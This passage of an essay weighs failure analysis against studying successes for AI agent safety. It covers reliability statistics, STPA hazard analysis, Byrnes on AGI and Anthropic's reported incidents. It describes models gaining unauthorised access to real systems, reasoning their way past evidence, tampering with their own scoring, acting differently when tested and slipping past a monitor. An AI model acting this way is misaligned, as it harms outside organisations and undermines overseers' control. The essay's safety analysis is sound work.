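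If the company counted halted tasks instead, at three in every 1,000, it would need only about five months. But it would have to assume that fewer halts meant less harm, when they could also mean that agents had become better at avoiding the monitor. Carson-Stevens and colleagues note that patient safety researchers often have to rely on such substitute measures, which funders and leading journals dislike.

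The lack of good outcome evidence therefore does not show that either method fails, because most of the studies could not have detected a modest reduction in harm and many did not look for one. A hospital should not tell patients that Learning from Excellence makes them safer, but it does not have to abandon the tool because one staff survey found no significant change.

Thin evidence weakens the case for replacing failure analysis more than the case for complementing it. To justify adding a review of successful work, an organisation only needs to believe that the review is worth the time it takes. The Norwegian ward's version took its team an hour every other week, plus some short conversations, so even a small benefit might be enough. More thorough methods take much longer. Two studies in the 2025 review required between 60 and 104 hours for observation alone.

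To justify replacing failure analysis, an organisation also has to believe that it would gain more than it lost. None of these studies tested whether it would. The Birmingham hospital kept its separate error-reporting system throughout the antibiotic project. The Norwegian ward already discussed errors daily and introduced Learning from Excellence to balance those discussions. The Wishaw team used both approaches at once. Even if every reported benefit were real, it would be a benefit of adding one method to the other.

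A supporter of replacement could fairly answer that failure analysis should not be the default merely because it came first. This is a strong argument against some of what hospitals now do. An organisation that collects thousands of incident reports nobody reads could probably move some of that effort to studying everyday work and lose very little. The argument is much weaker against a careful investigation of a serious event, because the poor record of neglected reports is weak evidence of what such an investigation would find. An AI company that wants to free some of its reviewers' 100 hours should therefore start by cutting the time spent on halts it already understands, and keep the hours it spends on the deleted database.

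## How little a record without catastrophe proves

Serious harm is rare, so a company doing dangerous work can go years without causing any. Suppose the invented AI company has grown, and its agents have now finished ten million tasks without a catastrophe, such as permanently erasing a hospital's patient records. The company expects to run a billion tasks next year, and its managers want to know how much those ten million tasks should reassure them.

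### The rule of three

Surgeons faced the same question about keyhole operations in the 1990s, when some claimed to have had no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose every task has the same chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, and no task affects another. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with the record, statisticians usually ask when that chance falls to 5 percent:

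1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After ten million tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could therefore still be 3 catastrophes per 10 million tasks. At a billion tasks a year, that would mean 300 catastrophes annually.

The 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions for the sake of caution may make those decisions worse, and recommends using everything known about the risk instead. The record does rule out frequent catastrophes. If they happened once in a million tasks on average, the chance of completing ten million tasks without one would be about 1 in 22,000.

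### What one failure is worth

Suppose the managers have narrowed the rate of catastrophes down to either one in 10 million tasks or one in 100 million.

| What happens | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10 million | Chance if the rate is 1 in 100 million | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million tasks succeed | 37 percent | 90 percent | The lower rate, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| One task fails | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | The higher rate, by 10 to 1 |

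The company would need about 26 million successes to offset the evidence from one failure because, as with the careful and reckless agents, success is likely at either catastrophe rate. If the next task after the ten million successes ended in catastrophe, the evidence as a whole would favour the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

The table compares what a company learns by counting events, without investigating any of them, so it doesn't show that an hour spent studying a failure always teaches more than an hour spent studying a success. It also gives no reason to wait for failures, since an irreversible catastrophe is a terrible way to get an estimate.

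### The limits of testing

Software engineers worked through this problem in the early 1990s because of aircraft. Critical systems were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer should believe about a program when all they know is that it has run for some time without failing. If it has run for *t*₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so the observer can give it even odds of running for as long again. Even odds on a billion hours would require first watching it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Statisticians can dispute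 how to represent the observer's ignorance, but no reasonable choice would make the required observation period practical.

Running many copies of a system at once does not reveal rare failures soon enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

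Finding and fixing faults does not establish very high reliability either, which is a problem for the crudest form of Safety-I. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired the program after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failure to be confident that it hasn't.

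Very reliable software exists. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can know a system is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, though they do not deny that engineers can build one.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing could take 16 days. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that they had set one numerical limit for all software. By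 then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the value of such tests is limited by the quality of the simulation and of the program that judges the results.

A company can test an AI agent on millions of simulated tasks in isolated systems, but it then has to check whether those tasks resemble real ones and whether its grader would detect a disaster.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, think the problem is worse for AI. Engineers cannot test an autopilot for 114,000 years either, so they rely largely on a detailed understanding of how it works. Nobody understands a large machine-learning model in that way. Developers rely instead on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that these methods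 "deliver very low confidence". They add that the field lacks theories connecting what a test measures to what somebody deploying the system needs to know.

A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Suppose a model has 100 defects, each of which causes a catastrophe once in a billion tasks. Together they cause one catastrophe in every 10 million tasks, or about 100 a year at the invented company. The model still has a 37 percent chance of completing 10 million tasks without a catastrophe, and repairing one defect reduces the risk by only 1 percent.

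British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend independent checks on what an AI system does, rather than reliance on the model alone. They consider threats to humanity's existence remote, but agree that even a low probability of such a threat would call for massive assurance.

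### Which tasks belong in the count

The rule of three assumes that next year's tasks will be like last year's. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a past record is useful only if the future resembles the past, and it may not if the system is updated or its surroundings change. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about ordinary software. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers have no general way to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another.

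Suppose the current version of the company's model did only two million of the ten million tasks. In a tenth of those two million, the agent had access to something it could have destroyed, and next year customers will give agents such access in half of all tasks. Suppose also that the company would have noticed only half of any catastrophes, because some harm, such as a hidden security hole, can go undetected for months. Each row of this table adds one of these assumptions to the ones above it.

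| What the company takes into account | Clean tasks that count | Catastrophes it cannot rule out next year |
|---|---|---|
| The number of clean tasks only | 10,000,000 | 300 |
| The current model did two million of them | 2,000,000 | 1,500 |
| Agents will have dangerous access in half of tasks, up from a tenth | 200,000 | 7,500 |
| The company would have noticed only half of any catastrophes | 100,000 | 15,000 |

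In the third row, for example, 200,000 clean tasks with dangerous access leave a catastrophe rate of 1.5 in 100,000 possible. At that rate, the 500 million such tasks the company plans would produce 7,500 catastrophes. The figure would have stayed at 1,500 if the share of tasks with dangerous access had stayed at a tenth. A record made up mostly of tasks too trivial to go badly wrong is therefore not a problem as long as the mix stays the same. But companies usually give their agents more access because the record is good, and this changes the mix.

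The last row reflects a standard caution in medicine. When a study reports that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The tasks done by earlier versions should still count as some evidence about a new version, because the versions have much in common. In other branches of engineering, people can keep much of their confidence in a design through a long series of small, well-understood changes. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A new round of training can also change a model's behaviour in many places at once, so a version that differs little on average may differ a great deal in one rare situation.

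The company could instead treat each release as a single trial. According to Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine safe models in a row, that is 10/11, which leaves a 9 percent chance that the tenth will be unsafe.

Testing each version before release avoids some of these problems, but a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Suppose a new version goes through ten million simulated tasks without a catastrophe, but recognises nine in ten of them as tests and takes special care. Only the other million are evidence about real use, and they are consistent with a rate of up to 3,000 catastrophes per billion tasks. If the model recognises every test, the company learns nothing about the rate in real use, however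 many tests it runs. The company usually will not know what share of the tests the model recognised.

Tasks may not be independent either, since many agents run on the same model. If tasks succeed or fail in batches of 100, the ten million tasks amount to only 100,000 independent trials. By the original calculation, the company could still expect at most 300 bad episodes next year, but each would affect 100 customers.

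### When most of the harm is in events nobody has seen

The discussion so far has treated all catastrophes as equally severe. Actual losses vary enormously, and the largest may account for most of the expected harm even though they are the least likely to appear in the record. Statisticians call a distribution of losses heavy-tailed when extreme losses are rare but still far too likely to ignore.

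Here is an invented example in which each loss is ten times larger than the one above it but only five times rarer.

| Size of loss | Chance per task | Expected number in ten million tasks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 20 | $2 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 4 | $4 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 12.5 million | 0.8 | $8 million |
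| $100 million | 1 in 62.5 million | 0.16 | $16 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 312.5 million | 0.032 | $32 million |

The two largest kinds of loss make up $48 million of the $63 million in expected harm, or 76 percent. Yet the chance that neither will happen in ten million tasks is 83 percent. The company would probably look back on a long list of small losses and conclude that its agents were fairly cheap to insure. But it should expect about three $1 billion losses in the following billion tasks.

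EUROCONTROL's advice to choose events by frequency rather than severity fits this example poorly, because four-fifths of the losses are $10,000 each and together they cause less than 2 percent of the expected harm.

The result depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If each loss were 20 times rarer than the one a tenth its size, the two largest kinds would account for only about 5 percent of the expected harm, and the company could learn most of what it needed from ordinary failures. If each were less than ten times rarer, larger losses would contribute more to the expected harm than smaller ones. Nobody knows whether the factor for AI agents is above or below ten, and it may differ from one use to another. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them often enough.

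A clean record cannot show the shape of the tail, because the events that would reveal it are missing. Expected harm also depends on the largest possible loss. If the example had one more row, for losses of $10 billion, the expected harm would roughly double, but the record of ten million tasks would almost certainly look the same.

### What studying successes adds to counting them

Safety-II's supporters can again reply that they study how successes come about. A reviewer who knows how successes came about has much more evidence than the observer in the earlier calculations, who knew only the record.

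The mathematics supports this reply. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in very high reliability must come mostly from strong beliefs held before the test, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a clean record can count for about ten times as much when engineers have good reasons to trust the design.

Suppose engineers have examined an agent's permissions and are 90 percent sure that it cannot erase the hospital's records. After any number of tasks without an erasure, they can be about 93 percent confident that the agent will complete ten times as many more without one, even assuming the worst possible failure rate if they are wrong about the permissions. An observer with only the record could be just 9 percent confident. Nearly all of the difference comes from understanding the permissions, and the clean record may add as little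 as three percentage points to the engineers' original 90 percent.

That kind of understanding often comes from hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Showing that the core does not contain enough of the right material is a much stronger argument than estimating how unlikely such an explosion is.

Studying successes can also uncover recoveries. Suppose reviewers examine the ten million tasks and find that agents tried to send out confidential files 200 times and a filter stopped every attempt. This finding alone does not lower the original limit. By the rule of three, the filter could still miss up to 3 in 200 attempts. With 200 attempts in ten million tasks, that is up to 3 leaks in ten million tasks, the same limit as before.

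But the company now knows that its safety depends on the filter, and can test the filter directly. If it made 100,000 similar attempts in an isolated system and the filter stopped every one, the limit would fall by a factor of 500, to 6 in 10 billion. A reviewer who studied only failures would have had no reason to look at the filter, because it had never failed. This seems to be the strongest argument for Safety-II in the debate about rare catastrophes.

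It depends on the staged attempts resembling the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar hope about software, that several separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, the company's tests may miss the strangest attempts to send out a file, which may also be the most likely to get past the filter.

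Close study of ordinary work can also reveal margins, meaning how far the work is from going wrong. A company might learn that its reviewers catch nearly every planted flaw when they have 40 outputs to check but start to miss more at 60. It could then keep the queue below 50 before a real failure occurs.

Margins are less useful for the agents themselves. An engineer who has tested a bridge at twice its normal load can be fairly confident that it will hold slightly more than normal, because added weight strains a bridge predictably. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because particular circumstances coincide, not because a measurable stress has become too great. An agent that handles a million-line program safely could still go wrong because of one odd instruction in a short file.

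Safety-II's supporters can fairly say that this is their own theory of accidents, in which ordinary variations combine in an unusual way. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the claim that serious failures increasingly start this way, and think that such failures require people to look at the whole system, not just its separate parts. Studying everyday work would help reviewers learn which variations are common and which might combine. But *k* independent yes-or-no variations have 2ᵏ combinations. Thirty variations give more than a billion, so ten million tasks could have covered at most 1 percent of them.

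No one can observe how people or agents cope with conditions that have never arisen. Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand specified extremes, such as the largest tsunami they consider credible. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience within those limits, which engineers can often achieve with backups and fault tolerance, from resilience beyond them, which is much harder to achieve. A crew's good work on ordinary days is some evidence of skill and teamwork that may help in an extreme event, but it does not show whether the instruments will still work.

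Aviation has the same weakness despite its excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to check software against its specification. The software failures came from requirements that missed a hazard, such as the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

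## What failure analysis can do when a failure cannot be undone

An investigation comes too late for the people an accident has already harmed, but it can protect others. Kroll and colleagues repeat a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". If an AI agent permanently erased one hospital's patient records, other hospitals could learn from the disaster in the same way. Some researchers fear that AI could also cause failures with no next time, for example if AI systems took control away from people for good. Their concern leads to a short argument:

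1. Some AI failures may be irreversible, and too large for anybody to accept even once.
2. Nobody can prevent such a failure with lessons learned from it afterwards.
3. People therefore have to find its causes beforehand.

The argument counts against studying only successes, because uneventful work may show no sign of how a catastrophe would begin. It counts equally against waiting for accidents and then investigating them, so a company that accepts it needs a way to study failures it has not had.

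People disagree mostly about the first premise. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The comparison is loose because Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk, while the survey respondents could only guess.

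The argument does not depend on extinction, so it still applies if one rejects the whole framing of existential risk, as Kroll and colleagues do. They think that worrying about hypothetical inventions draws attention away from how people, incentives and machines interact to cause harm in real systems. In the case of the invented company, patients could die for lack of the erased records, and the company could not restore the records. Its managers would have good reason to look for the causes first even if they thought extinction was a fantasy.

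### Errors that leave no chance to correct them

Safety-II relies on people to notice unexpected problems and adapt. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) object in *Variability* that this is a form of trial, error and correction, which needs an error to correct, and that error may be fatal. They argue that Safety-II and resilience engineering implicitly assume that a system will never stray so far from safe operation that nobody can bring it back.

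A highway bridge with a significant chance of collapse is not safe enough to drive across, even though society can build another if it collapses and is in that sense resilient to collapsing bridges.

Their example of the limits of studying success is the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977. Air traffic control had diverted aircraft to a small airfield. The pilots and co-pilots differed greatly in experience, the controllers had limited English, and visibility was poor. Airlines routinely coped with each of these conditions, which kept flights moving. Before these adaptations combined at Tenerife, somebody who studied only successful flights could have described each of them as intelligent.

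The objection is a little unfair to resilience engineering, which counts anticipation among the abilities an organisation needs. A hospital that projects next month's admissions, for example, is preparing before anything goes wrong. Ale and colleagues are more convincing about how organisations may use the idea. Managers who expect their staff to cope with whatever happens can skip the analysis of what might go wrong and the expensive safeguards it might recommend, which is tempting when money is short.

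Coping is also harder when the system is fast. The agent in the invented company had erased an hour of orders before the monitor halted it, and no engineer had time to step in.

Ale and colleagues want organisations to study more than failures. When an investigator finds that somebody broke a rule before an accident, she also needs to know how often people break the same rule without an accident. The engineers who discussed *Challenger*'s seals lacked this kind of comparison. Ale and colleagues describe projects on British railways and in chemical plants that use records of ordinary operation to make such comparisons. In a later article, Ale and colleagues conclude that organisations need both the "belts" of Safety-I and the "braces" of Safety-II.

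### Failures that people can study in advance

For a company that has not had a catastrophe, precursors are the most obvious thing to study. Suppose the invented company would lose a hospital's records only if an agent issued a destructive command, the monitor missed it and the backup failed. Suppose also that each of these happens independently in one task in 1,000.

| What goes wrong in the same task | Expected number in ten million tasks |
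|---|---|
| One of the three | About 30,000 |
| Two of the three | About 30 |
| All three | 0.01 |

The company would almost certainly not see a catastrophe, but it could study about 30 cases in which only one safeguard or piece of luck prevented a catastrophe. If it then made backups fail a tenth as often, a catastrophe would be a tenth as likely.

This works because the three problems are independent. If an agent also deliberately issued the command, evaded the monitor and disabled the backup in one task in 100 million, the chance of catastrophe would be 11 times higher, but the expected number of precursors would stay the same. Precursors are therefore a good guide to the risk of accidents caused by a combination of ordinary mishaps, but a poor guide to the risk from an agent that defeats several safeguards at once.

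Developers can also cause failures on purpose in settings where they do no harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments, or sets of training tasks, that the company knew models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows what extensive cheating in training can lead to, but not how often this happens in practice.

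Some failures during training are also useful warnings. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently learned to please whoever might be grading it. Nobody had been harmed, but Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

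Accidents in other industries are a third source. Kroll and colleagues argue that people wrongly regard famous disasters as unforeseeable, when somebody usually knew about the hazard and the organisation failed to act. One of their cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators trusted the design so much that they repeatedly ignored or discounted incidents.

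They find similar problems in AI. The developers of a model that allocated extra healthcare worried about racial bias from the start, but did not see that their own measure of illness introduced it. They used each patient's past healthcare costs to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

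These cases complicate the third step of the argument. Finding the causes of an accident beforehand is not enough if the people who find them cannot get anyone to act, so the analysis needs to cover management as well as the machines.

### How STPA works

STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method that tries to do this. It comes from the work of Leveson. Her main objection to Safety-I was that engineers had never waited for accidents in the way Hollnagel describes. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an incomplete picture of why accidents happen. Analysts use many of the older tools to find components that could break, whereas they use STPA to find commands and decisions that could be unsafe even if every component works as designed.

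Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read secret code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the outcomes that the company cannot accept, then the states that could lead to them. One loss is the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, which is that the agent must not send such data out.
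2. **The control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back. It includes people and teams as well as software. In this case, a safety team can shut the agent down.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if somebody failed to give it, gave it when they should not have, gave it at the wrong time or kept it in force for the wrong length of time. The safety team could, for example, shut the agent down too late after an attempt to steal data.
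4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. In the scenario that Mylius develops, the team detects the attempted theft but lets the agent finish some urgent research under closer monitoring, and the theft succeeds.

Mylius suggests several causes for the delay. The company's wish for fast research conflicts with its security rules. The team wrongly believes closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff cannot overrule the heads of research, and whoever makes the decision underestimates how harmful a theft would be compared with a delay.

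The company can work on these causes before anything happens. It could let the engineer on duty shut down an agent without asking the research managers, and decide in advance how much lost research time it will accept. Testing only the monitor would not have led to either measure, because the monitor works in this scenario.

The scenario resembles what Safety-II's supporters call everyday work, in which people adjust a rule under pressure and usually nothing bad follows. A company could check whether the scenario is realistic by looking at how long its staff took to act on earlier warnings, including those that turned out to be harmless.

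The evidence that STPA prevents accidents in AI is still thin. Mylius compares his results with an existing safety argument for the same agent, but that argument was only a sketch, so his finding gaps in it is unsurprising. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a software service. Their estimate that an analysis at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents is encouraging, but they made it in hindsight.

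STPA can also miss hazards that nobody thinks of, even though it makes people search methodically. Mylius assumed that somebody had already drawn up a list of 18 hazards, and he analysed one of them.

Incidents are still worth studying, partly because each one is a chance to find out what an earlier hazard analysis left out. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, has a companion method for investigating accidents, CAST. Both use the same kind of diagram, so a company that has done an STPA can begin a CAST investigation quickly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the theory behind both methods to help risk managers find ways people could lose control of AI systems.

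### Whether anybody can specify what advanced AI should do

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that engineers can apply their usual methods to the kind of AI that worries him most. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do what the most capable people do. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work alongside engineers who built equipment that had to work the first time. Some made a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could test the sensor first.

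The sensor worked. According to Byrnes, such projects succeed because the engineers know exactly what the device should do and the conditions it will operate in. They also understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they check those predictions against many different tests.

He then imagines an AI that could build a company like Amazon, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AI in his position would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of, which is also why engineers could not write its specification.

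Byrnes still regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for advanced AI, because its first chance to seize power irreversibly would be like the probe's first flight into the sun's atmosphere, with "no do-overs". But he says that nobody yet knows how to apply those practices to AI. He guesses that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions.

Several readers replied that engineers need to specify only what the AI must not do. One of them cited Leveson's methods, and another pointed out that the law already forbids certain acts without prescribing how to run a business. STPA works this way. Mylius's constraint forbids the agent from sending out secrets but doesn't specify how it should do research.

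Byrnes answers that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit of the list, its developers might as well write "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys that instruction.

His answer is persuasive for rules that the AI has to interpret, but less so for limits on the AI's surroundings. If an agent's credentials do not let it delete records, it does not have to understand or accept a rule against deleting them. Troynikov suggests that engineers concentrate on things they can measure, such as the computing power and electricity an AI uses. A switch that cuts power to a data centre is much simpler than the AI inside, so engineers can make it very reliable.

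Such limits also have weaknesses. Someone has to decide to use the switch, and Mylius's scenario shows how a team might delay that decision. A sufficiently capable AI might also get around limits that work on today's agents. The limits are probably most useful now, while companies can still choose what their agents have access to.

Another reader would settle for making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compares this to designing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast through cold rain. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable on the track and still crash on the road. MIRI's engineer has a similar worry but goes further. He thinks people should not build superintelligent AI until they know how to do so safely, just as mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough.

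Byrnes also considers the reply that AI will improve gradually, which would let developers learn from small failures before they face large ones. He answers by analogy that if a large atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth of the size without igniting it does not show that the large one is safe.

### Whether small failures resemble large ones

With the bomb, the small event gives no warning. Studying precursors and failed tests makes sense only if AI is usually different, with visible small failures that have the same causes as large ones.

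An engineer at MIRI explains why people might not notice some failures. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare stays hidden until she needs it. Evident failures that are not catastrophic give people a chance to learn. Hidden failures are often in emergency equipment that nobody routinely uses, so they make some other problem worse. He fears that developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to hide its deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

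Anthropic's incidents are a more direct test of whether small failures resemble large ones. In 2026 the company discovered four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a fictional scenario and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

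Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed one. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed some records, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, gave 9.2 million of them a closer automated review, and found nothing else as serious. It learned what to look for from another company's failure, but it found its own failures by searching a huge number of runs that had mostly gone well.

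Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, revises the company's first diagnosis, which was too simple. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. The September paper identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic admits that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

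The researchers learned most by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence in front of them. The three incidents they studied in depth turned out to differ:

- Claude Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped its attack after realising that it was on the real internet. In most reruns it carried on, so the better ending may have been luck.
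- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

An investigator who looked only at the misconfiguration would have learned none of this. Anthropic acknowledges that closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but the models would have behaved just as badly the next time somebody left a connection open.

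The investigation also found that one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish and one without them. Employees found the version without those tasks much more usable, and the safety tests showed only a small difference, so Anthropic chose that version, which looked like a success by the measures the company had at the time. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks probably made the model less safe.

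These findings partly support the idea that small failures resemble large ones. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before and described them in the reports it publishes with new models. In one earlier test, a model had justified fixing prices after calling it unethical. Anthropic therefore concludes that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported, but not a new kind of failure.

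However, the milder cases did not show how bad the severe ones would be. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of failures this serious. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Frequency was also a poor guide. When Anthropic later sorted the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training by type, the most common excuse was that the tests would not check something, at 42.1 percent of flagged cases. The excuse that mattered most in the incident, that the situation was not real, made up only 0.5 percent. A reviewer who followed EUROCONTROL's advice to choose events by frequency would have reached that excuse late, if at all.

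A general score for biased reasoning also failed to identify the most dangerous model. In simulated tests, graders scored this reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7. But in a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22 percent. Anthropic warns against reading the exact rates too closely, since its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the situation was fake. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a company should test for the harmful act itself as well as the biased reasoning behind it.

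All this comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself, though the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incidents are also weak evidence about the failures that Byrnes fears, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic calls the incidents "warning shots", which is reasonable for the faults it found, but other failures may come without warning. For example, a model that was hiding its aims might produce no small failures to study.

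Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that a test environment is sealed, that the task has a solution and that somebody is monitoring the run. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement about access would be false and may lead the model to doubt whether anything it sees is real.

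### Which failures companies have to report

Other companies could make these changes because Anthropic published its findings, which the law might not have required it to do. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main legal definitions, which differ on whether an event has to cause harm before a company must report it.

The incident reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act mostly apply after harm has happened. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest.

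California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

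New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, which is very late to start learning.

Here is how the two main definitions would probably apply to the invented company's three halted tasks, if the laws covered the company at all.

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
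| An agent deletes an hour of orders | Reportable only if this is serious harm to property | Not reportable |
| A password upload fails because a website is down | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| An agent edits the script that logs its actions | Not reportable | Reportable only if the agent was deceiving its developer and the risk of catastrophe had materially risen |

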